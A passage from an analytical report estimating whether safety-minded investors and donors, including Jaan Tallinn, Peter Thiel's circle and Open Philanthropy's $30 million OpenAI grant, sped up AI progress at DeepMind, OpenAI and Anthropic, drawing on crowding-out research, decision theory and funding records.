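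*The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) reports the result most favourable to the replacement argument. It examines applications for standard research grants from the US National Institutes of Health between 1980 and 2000, and finds that winning a grant of roughly $1.7 million led to only one more publication over the next five years, an increase of about 7%. Jacob and Lefgren suggest that researchers who narrowly missed out found the money elsewhere. However, they measured publications, not the funding researchers received, so the result could also mean that extra money produces few extra papers.

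In *The Matthew Effect in Science Funding*, Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) found nearly the opposite among early-career scientists in the Netherlands. Those who narrowly won a first grant received more than twice as much research money over the next eight years as those who narrowly lost. Part of the gap arose because those who lost applied for other grants less often, which gave other funders fewer chances to replace the money.

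Start-ups are a closer match to AI labs. In *Financing Innovation* (2017), Sabrina Howell studied small energy-technology firms that applied for grants from the US Department of Energy, which ranks its applicants. A first grant of about $150,000 raised a firm's chance of later getting venture capital from 10% to 19%. A second grant of about $1 million had little effect. Howell concluded that the first grant helped by paying for prototypes, rather than by certifying to investors that the firm was good. This is some evidence against the idea that early money matters as a signal to later investors. But a government grant is quite a different signal from the backing of someone famous for worrying about AI, and Howell didn't study the effect on recruiting.

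An older study of the same federal grant scheme for small firms had a different result. *The Effects of Government-Industry R&D Programs on Private R&D* (Scott Wallsten, 2000) found that the grants displaced the firms' own research spending dollar for dollar.

The evidence on charities, which is relevant to OpenAI's non-profit years, is also mixed. Andreoni and Payne (2011), in *Is Crowding Out Due Entirely to Fundraising?*, used data from more than 8,000 charities and found that a government grant reduced private donations by about 75% of the grant's value. But Andreoni, Payne and Smith (2014), in *Do Grants to Charities Crowd Out Other Income?*, compared British charities that won lottery grants with charities that applied and lost, and found that the grants did not displace other income overall. The benefit was larger for small charities, and perhaps also when the grant was seed funding.

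Andreoni and Payne attributed most of the 75% crowding out they found to charities cutting back on fundraising once they had a grant, rather than to donors losing interest. AI founders presumably also stop looking for investors when they have enough money. So a funding round with no recorded rival offers is weak evidence that other investors would have refused, because the founders may never have asked them.

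All these studies follow the recipient, but a speed-up concerns the whole field, where one lab may gain what another loses. David, Hall and Toole (2000) reviewed several decades of research in *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?* and found that about a third of the studies reported that public money displaced private money. Studies of single firms reported this more often than studies of whole industries or countries. Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, used changes in military research budgets, which governments usually make for reasons unrelated to a particular industry's prospects. They found that 10% more public research money led to 5–6% more private research spending in the same industry, which this report calls a catalytic effect.

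Together, the studies suggest that small early sums make a considerable difference to little-known recipients, while large sums for established ones mostly replace money that others would have provided. If so, DeepMind's first investors seem hard to replace. Anthropic is harder to classify because it was a new company with famous founders.

There are two reasons to expect more replacement at AI labs than in these studies. First, comparisons around a cut-off describe borderline applicants, and the founders of the frontier labs were far from borderline, at least by 2021. Second, a company that has decided to sell a fixed number of shares must turn one buyer away to admit another, whereas a scientist can accept two grants. On the other hand, replacement may have been less likely in the early years, because few people were funding general AI in 2010. The agencies in these studies fund thousands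 of similar projects, and a researcher who loses one grant can apply to many other funders.

### The moral reply

Many people think the replacement argument excuses too much, even if all its premises are true. An arms dealer could make the same argument, and so could a lawyer who hides money for a dictator. If ten investors are all willing to fund something harmful, each can truthfully say that the others would have funded it anyway, and by this reasoning none of them is responsible.

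Tallinn's aim of displacing money from investors who don't care has a close parallel in a case the philosopher Bernard Williams described in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with J. J. C. Smart. George, a chemist who needs work, is offered a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man with no scruples, who will probably pursue the research more zealously. Williams observed that a utilitarian, who judges acts by their consequences, would tell George to take the job. Williams thought this left out George's integrity, meaning his own relation to what he does and cares about.

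Tallinn's defenders can accept all of this and still point out that it doesn't show whether his investment sped up AI progress. An investor may be wrong to fund a lab that would have been funded anyway, but the speed-up from that investment would still be close to zero. The objection affects estimates of the speed-up only when it changes which group's choice is being considered.

Some decision theories change it in this way. Causal decision theory, the standard view among economists, compares acts by their effects and holds everyone else's choices fixed. Under functional decision theory (FDT), which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2017, people should choose as though they were settling what everyone who reasons the same way will do. Suppose two identical copies of a person must each decide, without contact, whether to cooperate or cheat, and each does better by cheating, whatever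 the other does. Causal decision theory recommends cheating, while FDT recommends cooperating, because the copies will make the same choice and both do better if they both cooperate.

The difference can be large for investors. Imagine ten like-minded backers who each put $10 million into a lab. If one drops out, outsiders replace all but $500,000 of that money. If all ten drop out, outsiders replace only half of the $100 million. The backers' individual effects therefore add up to $5 million, while their effect as a group that follows one policy is $50 million.

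Tallinn grants this. He wrote that the criticism of his investments is fair from the FDT perspective, and that in practice his policy is correlated with those of Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute. He later explained that he uses "FDT" loosely, to mean thinking about policies and how they would apply to people like him, rather than about single acts.

He was thinking of Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital money and on updateless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT. Anthropic invited Dai to invest in its initial round. Dai declined because he didn't want to signal that starting another AI lab was good for safety, or that he trusted Anthropic's key people to be careful enough. His doubts about them came partly from a private document by Dario Amodei on scaling up AI. Dai also wanted to avoid activities he thought increased the risk of human extinction, and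 he worried that owning shares would bias what he thought and said about the company.

Dai suspected that Anthropic had invited a number of people from the movement to invest partly for their implicit endorsement. He doubted that it wanted oversight from people who cared about safety. As he remembers it, they would have invested through a separate legal vehicle, and its manager, who wasn't known for worrying about AI, would have held their votes.

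One defender of investing replied to him that his money would have been trivial compared with the company's other funding, and that he could have invested while saying publicly that he wasn't endorsing anything. The critic who stressed early recruiting answered that companies tend to shut investors who criticize them out of later rounds, and that an investor who lobbies for tighter regulation could lose a lot of money. If this is right, a safety-minded investor also gives up some freedom to oppose the lab, a loss the replacement argument leaves out.

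None of Dai's reasons depends on FDT, and he doesn't endorse using it here. He finds the theory too unsettled to apply in practice and relies mainly on ordinary game theory and common-sense ethics. His best guess is that human choices have very little of the logical correlation that FDT requires. People differ in their appetite for risk, their feelings about spending and donating, and their guesses about other people's intentions, so two investors may reach the same decision in quite different ways. He suspects that if someone worked out the mathematics, the group whose choices move with a given person's would be tiny, basically copies of that person in other possible universes. Tallinn's group would then not include Moskovitz. One objection is that correlation could come in degrees, so a partial similarity between two investors would still matter somewhat.

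Investors can influence one another without any exotic theory, though, because they talk. Holden Karnofsky advised Moskovitz to invest in Anthropic, and Tallinn discussed the question with Yudkowsky and Soares around the time of his own decision. If one prominent backer had refused and publicly explained why, others might have followed, and the founders would then have had to replace several investors at once. How many would have followed depends on a few dozen people in 2021. Dai, the best-known person to refuse, didn't talk publicly about his decision until 2023.

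## Would DeepMind have started without its first backers?

DeepMind's first investor was probably harder to replace than any later lab's, but the field changed so much over the next three years that if that investor had refused, the founders might have been delayed by only a year or two.

### How the founders reached Peter Thiel

Demis Hassabis had been a chess prodigy, a video-game designer and a neuroscientist before he founded DeepMind. His co-founders were Mustafa Suleyman, an old friend, and Shane Legg, whom he met at University College London. Legg was set on building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a program that can do any intellectual task a person can.

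The founders wanted Thiel's money in particular. Thiel paid for the Singularity Summit, a conference for people who expected machine intelligence to improve itself rapidly. Hassabis spent a year trying to get an invitation, according to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a magazine account that draws on 25 mostly anonymous sources. He spoke there in August 2010 about a neuroscience approach to AGI, but he mainly needed a minute with Thiel. He used it to talk about chess, which Thiel also played, and about how the bishop and the knight have different strengths but the same value. Business Insider, citing the New York Times, reports that Thiel agreed to meet all three founders the next day and later invested about $2.25 million.

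That was £1.4 million of a £2 million first round, which Startup-Book's *Two great recent startup stories* (2025) dates to February 2011.

Accounts differ on who made the introduction to Thiel. Millicosm's *Book Review*, about Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine*, says Legg introduced Hassabis to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who then introduced both men to Thiel. Yudkowsky was already well known for warning about AI, and his research institute ran the Summit. But NBR's *The two men who created artificial intelligence*, a review of Parmy Olson's book *Supremacy*, credits Legg's own friendship with Thiel.

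Yudkowsky's introduction was easy to replace if Legg already knew Thiel. The Summit was harder to replace because it brought together a billionaire who believed in AGI and people who wanted to build it. Thiel didn't go there out of fear of AI. Hodson recounts that Thiel told the 2009 Summit he worried less about a robot uprising than about the Singularity taking too long. So DeepMind's largest early backer wanted AI sooner, and the safety-minded circle contributed to the company's start mainly by providing a place to meet him.

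### Did other investors turn DeepMind down?

Hassabis has said that the first money was very hard to find. Tremendous' *Why almost every investor passed on DeepMind* (2026), a post by an angel investor, claims that Hassabis pitched countless investors and almost all said no, though it names none of them. The angel investor admits he would have passed too, because DeepMind had no product, no revenue and no obvious way to get any. Legg told Olson that they needed someone "crazy enough to fund an AGI company" who could afford to lose a few million.

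In a popular story, which Mallaby told at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*, a London financier gives Hassabis too much to drink over lunch and then offers him a job as a currency trader. The story is poor evidence about British investors in 2010 because it concerns Elixir, the games company Hassabis started in the late 1990s.

Most of these accounts also come from the founders or from writers who interviewed them, and they may overstate how many people doubted the company because that makes a better story. Hassabis spent a year preparing to meet one investor, so he may not have asked many others for money.

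The price is better evidence that the founders had few alternatives. Mallaby says Thiel's $2 million was a "derisively small amount" for half the company, and that the founders accepted it because they had no plan B. Founders with several interested investors don't usually sell half their company for so little. By contrast, Tallinn thinks Anthropic's founders might have got a better price without him.

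By 2013, DeepMind could apparently raise money without Thiel, its main backer. It raised £15 million around the turn of 2012 and another £25 million in 2013, according to Startup-Book. Thiel stopped investing between the two rounds. *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Mallaby's biography, reports that by late 2012 he found the company too expensive and too mainstream to put in more money. Mallaby adds that Thiel's partners kept asking where the product was. The 2013 round was DeepMind's largest and presumably came from other people, which makes it the closest thing to a test of the replacement argument at DeepMind.

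Other investors didn't necessarily believe in DeepMind's goals. *The Solution to Europe's AI Investing Problem* (Olson, 2025) describes a 2013 lunch at which one of its London backers, who had already invested, questioned the founders' ambitions.

Tallinn invested in this later period, when DeepMind could raise money more easily. He missed the first round, so he can't have affected whether the company started. His fund presumably paid less for its stake than the stake was worth at the sale, so he supplied under a tenth of the roughly £42 million DeepMind raised.

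Semafor reports that Jaan Tallinn put over $100 million into more than 100 start-ups, including DeepMind, in the hope of steering AI towards safety. As a rule, he tries not to accelerate the companies he backs, but his money could still have sped DeepMind up a little.

### What if Thiel had said no?

The founders might have started smaller. Other investors supplied £600,000 of the first round, though some of them may have joined only because Thiel did. Hassabis had also sketched a plan to fund research by designing games. He had tried something similar at Elixir, which put early AI into ambitious games and closed in 2005 after several flopped. A second attempt could have kept a few researchers employed, but they would have spent much of their time on games.

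They could also have stayed in academia, since Hassabis and Legg had both worked at University College London. The early research didn't need enormous computers, so a university group could have done some of it. But the group would have struggled to hire dozens of people to work towards one goal. Hodson also writes that researchers liked DeepMind partly because it freed them from academic pressures.

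The founders could also have gone to Google, which set up its own deep-learning team, Google Brain, in 2011 and whose co-founder Larry Page had long been interested in AI. There they would have had far more computing power but less control. They would also have found it harder to recruit from Europe, where Hassabis saw talent that American companies were overlooking. Google Brain started within about a year of DeepMind, though Hassabis told Fortune (2026) he had known that DeepMind would have the field to itself for four or five years.

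DeepMind's founders could also have waited. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, entered a neural network in ImageNet, a contest in recognizing what photographs show. Their error rate was about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up, and they had trained the network on two graphics cards made for video games. Their work did not depend on DeepMind. Within months they auctioned their new company, and Cade Metz recounts in *Genius Makers* (2021) that Google won with a bid of $44 million, against Microsoft, the Chinese search company Baidu and DeepMind itself.

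That auction took place about two years after Thiel's decision. After it, a founder with Hassabis's record and a plan for AGI would have found investors much more easily. If Thiel had refused and Hassabis had kept trying, a serious DeepMind would probably have been delayed by one to two years. Hiring would then have been harder, because Google and Facebook were by that time paying well for the same people. DeepMind might have stayed small, or Google might have hired the founders directly.

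### What did DeepMind's own research bring forward?

DeepMind's first famous result came in December 2013, shortly before the sale. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error, to train a neural network to play seven Atari video games. The network's only inputs were the screen and the score. It beat earlier methods on six of the games and an expert human player on three.

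Much of what DeepMind needed for its Atari work already existed elsewhere. Researchers at the University of Alberta had built the software that turned Atari games into a standard test, and Gerald Tesauro of IBM had combined a neural network with reinforcement learning to play backgammon in the early 1990s. After the Toronto result, somebody would probably have tried a deep network on Atari within a few years.

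AlphaGo is stronger evidence that DeepMind sped up AI progress. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. Hodson notes that this came a decade earlier than experts had predicted, but we can't use their predictions to estimate what would have happened without DeepMind, because they were about a world that included it. Rivals were already working on the problem. Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey at Edinburgh had trained deep networks to choose Go moves in 2014, and in late 2015 Yuandong Tian and Yan Zhu at Facebook described a program that combined such a network with search and played like a strong amateur. AlphaGo was far better than either. Without it, a program might have taken a few more years to beat a top player, but a ten-year delay is hard to believe.

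Neither result led directly to ChatGPT. Google researchers outside DeepMind published the transformer in 2017. The LessWrong *Book review* says that DeepMind underestimated the gains from scale around 2019 and fell behind for a while. Reinforcement learning has since become important in training language models, so DeepMind's early work may have mattered more for recent systems than for the first large ones.

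### The purchase and the reaction

The bigger effect may have come from how other people responded to DeepMind, and Thiel's investment contributed to that beyond the money it provided. Mallaby says Elon Musk and Hassabis met because Thiel had funded both of them. Musk explained that people could escape to Mars if something went wrong on Earth. Hassabis replied that his AI could build a rocket and follow them. After a long silence, Musk said he wanted to do AI too.

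Musk bought shares in DeepMind and boasted about them to Page, which may have helped prompt Google's bid, according to the LessWrong *Book review*. Facebook offered more money than Google, but Hassabis decided that Mark Zuckerberg didn't see why AI mattered more than 3D printing. Musk also tried to buy the company, and Hassabis pointed out that Musk had no serious computing power. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for £400 million.

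Sources disagree about whether DeepMind had to sell. Hodson writes that it had plenty of cash, while Mallaby thinks the research needed too much capital for an independent company. Both could be right. The £25 million DeepMind raised in 2013 was a lot for a start-up, but it would have covered less than six months of losses at the 2015 rate of £54.3 million a year.

Google gave DeepMind far more money than its earlier investors had. By Hodson's figures, DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017, nearly seven times what it had raised from all its investors before the sale. Thiel's £1.4 million can't be credited with all of this. Google already had Google Brain and had bought Hinton's company, so without DeepMind it would surely have spent some of the money on other AI researchers. But it might have spent less. In Mallaby's account, as the LessWrong reviewer tells it, Google's chief executive Sundar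 Pichai sounded rather short-sighted about AI around 2017. A lab with its own leaders and a run of famous results was probably better at getting money from Google than separate new hires would have been.

The purchase also made Musk want a rival to Google, and he helped found OpenAI in 2015. AlphaGo then attracted interest from people who had never heard of DeepMind. About 280 million people watched its match with Lee Sedol, and the investor Kai-Fu Lee later called AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment". The Chinese government published a national AI plan in July 2017, two months after an improved AlphaGo beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie, though officials had presumably begun work on it before the match.

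Some of this competition would have arrived anyway. Facebook opened its own AI lab in December 2013, before Google bought DeepMind, and large firms had already bid against one another for Hinton's company. In *The toxoplasma of AGI doom and capabilities*, a LessWrong discussion of Yudkowsky's influence, one commenter doubts that even OpenAI made a pivotal difference. The commenter may be right, but the sequence from Thiel to Musk to Google, and then to a well-funded rival, looks much less inevitable than companies' general interest in deep learning.

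### How strong was replacement here?

DeepMind's first backers would have been hard to replace, and clearly harder than the backers of labs that raised money after 2020. This judgement rests mainly on the low price Thiel paid and on how few people were funding AGI at the time. Evidence that another investor offered similar terms in 2010 would undermine it. Thiel was easy to replace in the 2013 round, since DeepMind raised £25 million after he had stopped investing.

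If Thiel had refused to invest and this had delayed DeepMind by 18 months, and if the lab and the reactions to it accounted for a tenth of the field's growth, AI progress would have slipped by roughly eight weeks, or four if the field later made up half the delay. If that share were a third, the slip would be about three months after the same catch-up. Nobody has measured the share, and it affects the answer more than any detail of the first funding round.

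The safety-minded circle is responsible for only part of this speedup. If the Summit doubled the chance that Thiel would invest, it accounts for half of the speedup, or between two and six weeks. Tallinn's investment adds very little.

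## Did the 30 million dollar grant speed up OpenAI?

OpenAI opened in December 2015, more than a year before Open Philanthropy recommended its grant, so the grant can't have affected whether the lab started. Worry about the dangers of AI could have played a part, because Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who planned the lab together, had both warned about them in public.

### Why Musk and Altman wanted a lab

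Musk and Altman had both read *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that people might lose control of a machine much more intelligent than they are. Musk recommended the book on Twitter and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In January 2015 he attended a Future of Life Institute conference in Puerto Rico for AI researchers and people who feared the results of AI research, and soon afterwards he gave the institute $10 million for safety research. In February Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival.

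*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* begins with an email from Altman to Musk on 25 May 2015. Altman had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. This is a replacement argument, applied to a whole lab instead of an investor. It doesn't account for the possibility that a new competitor would make Google move faster.

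In June, Altman told Musk that safety should be a "first-class requirement", according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). He also suggested that Dustin Moskovitz could help govern the lab, nearly two years before it received Moskovitz's money.

Altman had good reason to stress safety when writing to a billionaire who had just given $10 million to the cause. In 2017, two of his co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, asked him whether AGI was truly his primary motivation and how it affected his political goals. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Altman explained in court that he had been thinking of running for governor of California.

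Musk's motives were mixed too. He told jurors that OpenAI was a non-profit because he worried about safety and didn't want companies like Google to have sole control of AI, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI's lawyer told them that Musk's ultimate goal was to beat Google, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The two motives overlap, since Musk's fear was partly about what Google would do with AI. Musk also testified that OpenAI would not exist without him. If so, the people who alarmed him about AI in 2014 and 2015 probably did more to speed up OpenAI than any later grant did.

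Musk had sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman betrayed the charity he helped to found. On 18 May 2026 a jury found that he had waited too long to sue, and the judge dismissed his claims, according to Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026). The court therefore never decided whether the founders had broken a promise. Musk said he would appeal. The judge also didn't want the trial to become a debate about AI's dangers, according to Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026). The trial evidence was more useful on OpenAI's finances in 2017 and 2018, the first two years of the grant.

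### What Open Philanthropy wanted

OpenAI had first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy responded with a bigger proposal, under which OpenAI would get $10 million a year to spend as it liked and Holden Karnofsky would get a seat on its board.

Open Philanthropy wanted to get close to a lab that was openly trying to build transformative AI, was advancing the field and employed top researchers. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted best. It expected such a lab to give safety researchers somewhere to work and make their concerns more respectable. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and argue for alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend), analysis of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research.

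The grant was large because Open Philanthropy was betting that transformative AI would arrive soon. It thought that if this happened within 20 years, OpenAI was fairly likely to be extraordinarily important, with far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. OpenAI has since become that important.

In its published reasoning, Open Philanthropy didn't mention that the money might bring dangerous AI forward. It expected general support for OpenAI to be "likely beneficial on its own", which suggests that it didn't see extra research there as a downside. It did record an earlier disagreement with OpenAI about whether to distribute AI widely, since it thought some breakthroughs might have to stay secret.

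### How much of OpenAI's budget did it cover?

People who discuss the grant often cite a report that OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its expenses. That would make $10 million roughly a third of the year's spending. The tax filings in ProPublica's *Openai Inc* show fairly similar proportions, with total expenses of $28.7 million for 2017. Cloud computing was therefore 28% of spending, and $10 million would have covered 35%.

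| Year | Donations to OpenAI's non-profit | Its spending | $10 million as a share of donations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $13.8 million | $11.2 million | Before the grant |
| 2017 | $33.2 million | $28.7 million | 30% |
| 2018 | $49.9 million | $51.5 million | 20% |
| 2019 | $33.6 million | $3.3 million | 30% |

The non-profit's spending fell sharply in 2019, presumably because a new for-profit subsidiary took over most of the costs. Donations over the four years add up to $130.5 million, and the full grant is 23% of that. OpenAI's own figures add up to a similar total, with less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else (OpenAI, 2024).

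Musk pledged $1 billion, according to a court filing by OpenAI (2025), but he testified that he gave $38 million. Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant was nearly four-fifths of what he gave. Cause IQ's *Program areas at OpenAI* shows that YC Org, a charity linked to Y Combinator, gave $16.0 million in 2017 alone, though some of that may have originally come from other donors.

The yearly shares assume that Open Philanthropy paid in equal instalments, which isn't certain. Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*, a copy of the 2018 return, contains a note about a donor who pledged $20 million in 2017 and paid in 2018. The donor could be Gabe Newell, the head of the games company Valve, who gave $20 million in 2018 according to trial documents described by PC Gamer. It could also be Open Philanthropy, because the second and third years of its grant total $20 million. In that case, Open Philanthropy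 supplied 40% of the donations in 2018.

The grant was large for OpenAI at the time, even though Open Philanthropy said it was often hesitant to provide too much of any organization's income.

### Would OpenAI have found the money elsewhere?

Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for the grant, defended it in an exchange on the EA Forum after rereading messages from 2016 and talking to Karnofsky. He put the chance that OpenAI would not have started without the grant at "effectively 0%". He thought that OpenAI, with less money, would most likely have raised money again and created its for-profit company before 2019, though its first donors might have given more instead. He was quite sceptical that the grant had sped up AI, and hoped that it had slowed it down.

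OpenAI would have existed without the grant, and few critics claim otherwise. The more plausible worry, as one participant answered, is that OpenAI would have had less money or had to accept worse terms from someone else.

Another critic argued that frontier research depends on luck, and that more money buys more attempts. When an expensive experiment fails, whether the researchers adjust it and try again may depend on how much money they have left. The critic compared this to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a model impressive enough to attract a very large investor. With less money, OpenAI could have run out before it drew a winning ball.

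The example is easy to work out. With *n* draws, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - 0.99^{n}$$

OpenAI would have a 63% chance of success with $100 million and a 73% chance with $130 million, which is about what it actually raised. The grant would then have added ten percentage points, which is a lot. But if OpenAI had access to the full $1 billion that its backers announced in 2015, the last $30 million would have made practically no difference. The critic accepted that the effect must be small if much more money was available.

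Moskovitz rejected the analogy. He replied that OpenAI only needed to raise $30 million when its money ran out, at any valuation, and that this would have taken a much less impressive model than attracting a $1 billion investment. He had sat on the board of Vicarious, another AI lab, which did pure research for most of its life. Its funding rounds needed only modest milestones and someone excited about the story. He added that OpenAI could in theory have drawn on its original backers' pledges.

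The trial evidence makes those pledges look unreliable. In late 2017, during an argument over who would control a future for-profit company, Musk stopped his quarterly donations of $5 million. Altman testified that this left OpenAI close to running out of cash. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman covered salaries and running costs in the meantime. An extract from Gary Rivlin's book *AI Valley*, published by Big Think, describes Altman turning to Hoffman for help.

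OpenAI's tax return supports Altman's account of a severe shortage, although he had a legal interest in giving that account, since he was defending the decision to seek investors, and several witnesses called him dishonest. OpenAI had $6.5 million in cash at the end of 2017, enough for less than three months at that year's rate of spending, and it owed $3.0 million to its own officers, directors or senior staff. Without Open Philanthropy's first $10 million, all else equal, it would have run out of money in about mid-November 2017.

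Without the grant, the founders would have hired fewer people or asked for other funding earlier. OpenAI raised nearly $50 million in 2018, and its spending rose by 80% in the year after Musk, its biggest backer, stopped his steady donations. This is good evidence for Moskovitz's view that a bridging round was available.

However, OpenAI had hoped to raise $100 million that year, according to The Verge's *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017* (2026). It fell $50 million short, so it couldn't easily have replaced a missing $10 million, and it probably had a use for every dollar. Musk's lawyer argued in court that OpenAI could have raised much more from philanthropists, pointing out that Stanford had raised $3 billion, but Stanford has had much longer to build relationships with donors.

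Some of the money that filled the gap came from the same circle as the grant. The Verge's list of major donors includes Hoffman's and Moskovitz's foundations, Newell, Amazon's cloud business and Sam Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research. OpenAI also named Jaan Tallinn among its new donors in 2018. If Tallinn had made up for a missing contribution from Moskovitz, the grant itself would have had little effect, but safety-minded donors as a group would still have funded OpenAI.

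Critics also asked why OpenAI would give up a board seat if it had other ways to get the money. Moskovitz answered that new organizations often give seats to major backers, and that Altman's attitude had been closer to an open invitation than to a sale. OpenAI had asked only for safety funding, and Open Philanthropy proposed the larger sum, which supports his account. OpenAI therefore doesn't seem to have been selling a seat out of desperation, though it may have become more dependent on the money after Musk stopped paying.

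### Could the grant have slowed OpenAI down?

Moskovitz's hope that the grant slowed AI progress depends on what an earlier for-profit company would have achieved. The founders were discussing a for-profit in August and September 2017, several months after the grant. They had concluded they needed far more computing power, but the talks failed because Musk wanted control. The additional donor money didn't remove the need for investors, though with less of it the founders might have agreed sooner.

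Musk wanted a majority of the shares, and later proposed folding OpenAI into Tesla. With $10 million less in the bank, Altman and the others would have been in a weaker position to refuse, and might also have settled on worse terms. The grant may therefore have mattered beyond the research it paid for. This is conjecture, and the effect on speed isn't obvious, because Musk could have paid for more computers but might have driven away the researchers.

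If OpenAI had created its for-profit company in 2018, it would probably have raised less than it did a year later, because it would have had weaker results to show. Altman testified that even after the board approved the for-profit, OpenAI raised far less than it wanted until Microsoft invested.

OpenAI spent about $4.3 million a month in 2018, so the $30 million grant covered roughly seven months of spending at that rate. Without the grant, OpenAI's later results might have been delayed by up to seven months if nobody had replaced the money, three and a half months if others had replaced half of it, or three weeks if they had replaced nine-tenths.

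The field as a whole would have lost less time than OpenAI. Suppose that OpenAI and the reactions to it accounted for a third of the field's growth, which is a fairly generous guess, and that the field later made up half of the delay. Then AI progress without the grant would have slipped by about five weeks if no one had replaced the money, two and a half weeks if others had replaced half of it, and three or four days if they had replaced nine-tenths. If others would have replaced half, the grant slowed OpenAI on balance only if, without it, OpenAI would have formed its for-profit company earlier and so brought large-scale investment forward by more than three and a half months. That could have happened, but a speed-up of days or a few weeks seems more likely.

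### Karnofsky's judgement

In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Karnofsky agreed that faster AI progress leaves less time to prepare and is bad, all else being equal. But he thought OpenAI had set important precedents and cared more about the risks than the company he would expect in its place. He didn't accept that OpenAI was a negative force, though he called the question highly debatable. He also said much of the grant's purpose was to take part in OpenAI's early decisions, not simply to boost the lab. The circulating transcript garbles his overall verdict, but he evidently didn't rank the grant among Open Philanthropy's worst.

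His comparison with another company assumes that someone would have taken OpenAI's place. It is also about how careful the lab was, so it could be correct even if the grant sped up AI progress.

Outsiders can't easily check what the board seat achieved. Moskovitz said only that Karnofsky made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged other leaders to spend time on them. Another forum user recalled a colleague of Karnofsky's saying that the seat had led to good changes, but that a confidentiality agreement kept her from describing them. OpenAI listed Karnofsky on the non-profit's board when it announced the for-profit company in 2019, so he was there for the decision that made Microsoft's investment possible. He left in 2021. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined that year and was one of the directors who removed Altman in November 2023. Altman returned within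 days, and Toner left the board.

One defender of the grant argued that it was an amazingly good deal if it made the AI race 0.001% faster and OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment. A critic replied that a 0.1% speed-up might well be too much. Over ten years, 0.001% comes to 53 minutes and 0.1% to less than four days. By the estimates above, the cash alone could have sped up AI progress by that much, even if others would have replaced nearly all of it. Whether the grant was still worthwhile depends mostly on the 5% gain in alignment focus, for which there is no public evidence.

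### The endorsement

Several people in these discussions think the grant's money had less effect than the endorsement it gave OpenAI. The endorsement may have helped OpenAI recruit, as Tallinn's backing may later have helped Anthropic. One critic, citing conversations at conferences and job boards, claimed that the relationship had led people to take jobs at OpenAI. The critic also suggested that it helped OpenAI present its products as safe, but admitted that it was unclear how much this mattered.

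OpenAI reported 113 employees on its 2018 tax return and spent about $456,000 per employee, including computers. At that rate, the grant's $10 million a year supported about 22 people. If other donors would have replaced half the money, the cash added about 11. The endorsement then mattered more than the cash if it attracted more than about 11 people whom OpenAI couldn't otherwise have hired, or fewer if they were exceptional. The endorsement could also have kept attracting people after the three years of payments ended.

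Nobody has published a count of the people who joined OpenAI because of the grant. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, the two safety-minded researchers closest to Open Philanthropy, were already at OpenAI when Open Philanthropy announced the grant, so it can't explain why they joined. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, believes that safety-minded staff sped up AI far more than the $30 million did, but he doubts that the grant was the reason most of them worked at OpenAI.

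## Would Anthropic have been funded anyway, and did it speed up its rivals?

Without its safety-minded backers, Anthropic could probably have raised a smaller first round from venture capitalists in 2021. The $580 million round that FTX led a year later would have been much harder to replace before ChatGPT came out. Even if both rounds were replaceable, Anthropic could still have made its rivals move faster.

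### Did venture capitalists want Anthropic in 2021?

Tallinn believes that the founders would have raised as much without him, perhaps at a better valuation. Newer testimony suggests otherwise. In April 2026 Anjney Midha, one of Anthropic's first investors, described the company's early days on 20VC's *Anj Midha on Investing $300M into Anthropic* (2026). The podcast billed the episode as the story of how 21 of 22 venture capitalists turned Anthropic down. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Silicon Valley’s big money is about to get a lot bigger* (2026) reports that venture firms dismissed the company as a science project and that people in effective altruism circles invested first.

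According to *The Early Days of Anthropic*, Podcast Digest's summary of the interview, the founders had hoped to raise $500 million and cut their target to $100 million. Most of the firms reportedly asked Midha what GPT-3 was. The summary's details may be unreliable, because it wrongly says that Sam Bankman-Fried invested in that first round, when he invested only in the second.

Everyone who tells this story has a stake in it. Midha looks far-sighted if nearly everyone else said no, and Tallinn looks less responsible for Anthropic if many others would have said yes. But Daniela Amodei supports Midha's account, recalling in Forbes' *Investing Superstar Yasmin Razavi Turned A $75 Million Check* (2026) that in 2021 "AI was not viewed as this supersexy, exciting thing" to invest in. Tallinn thinks the founders were wary of venture capital, but if Midha introduced them to 22 firms, they were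 at least willing to consider it.

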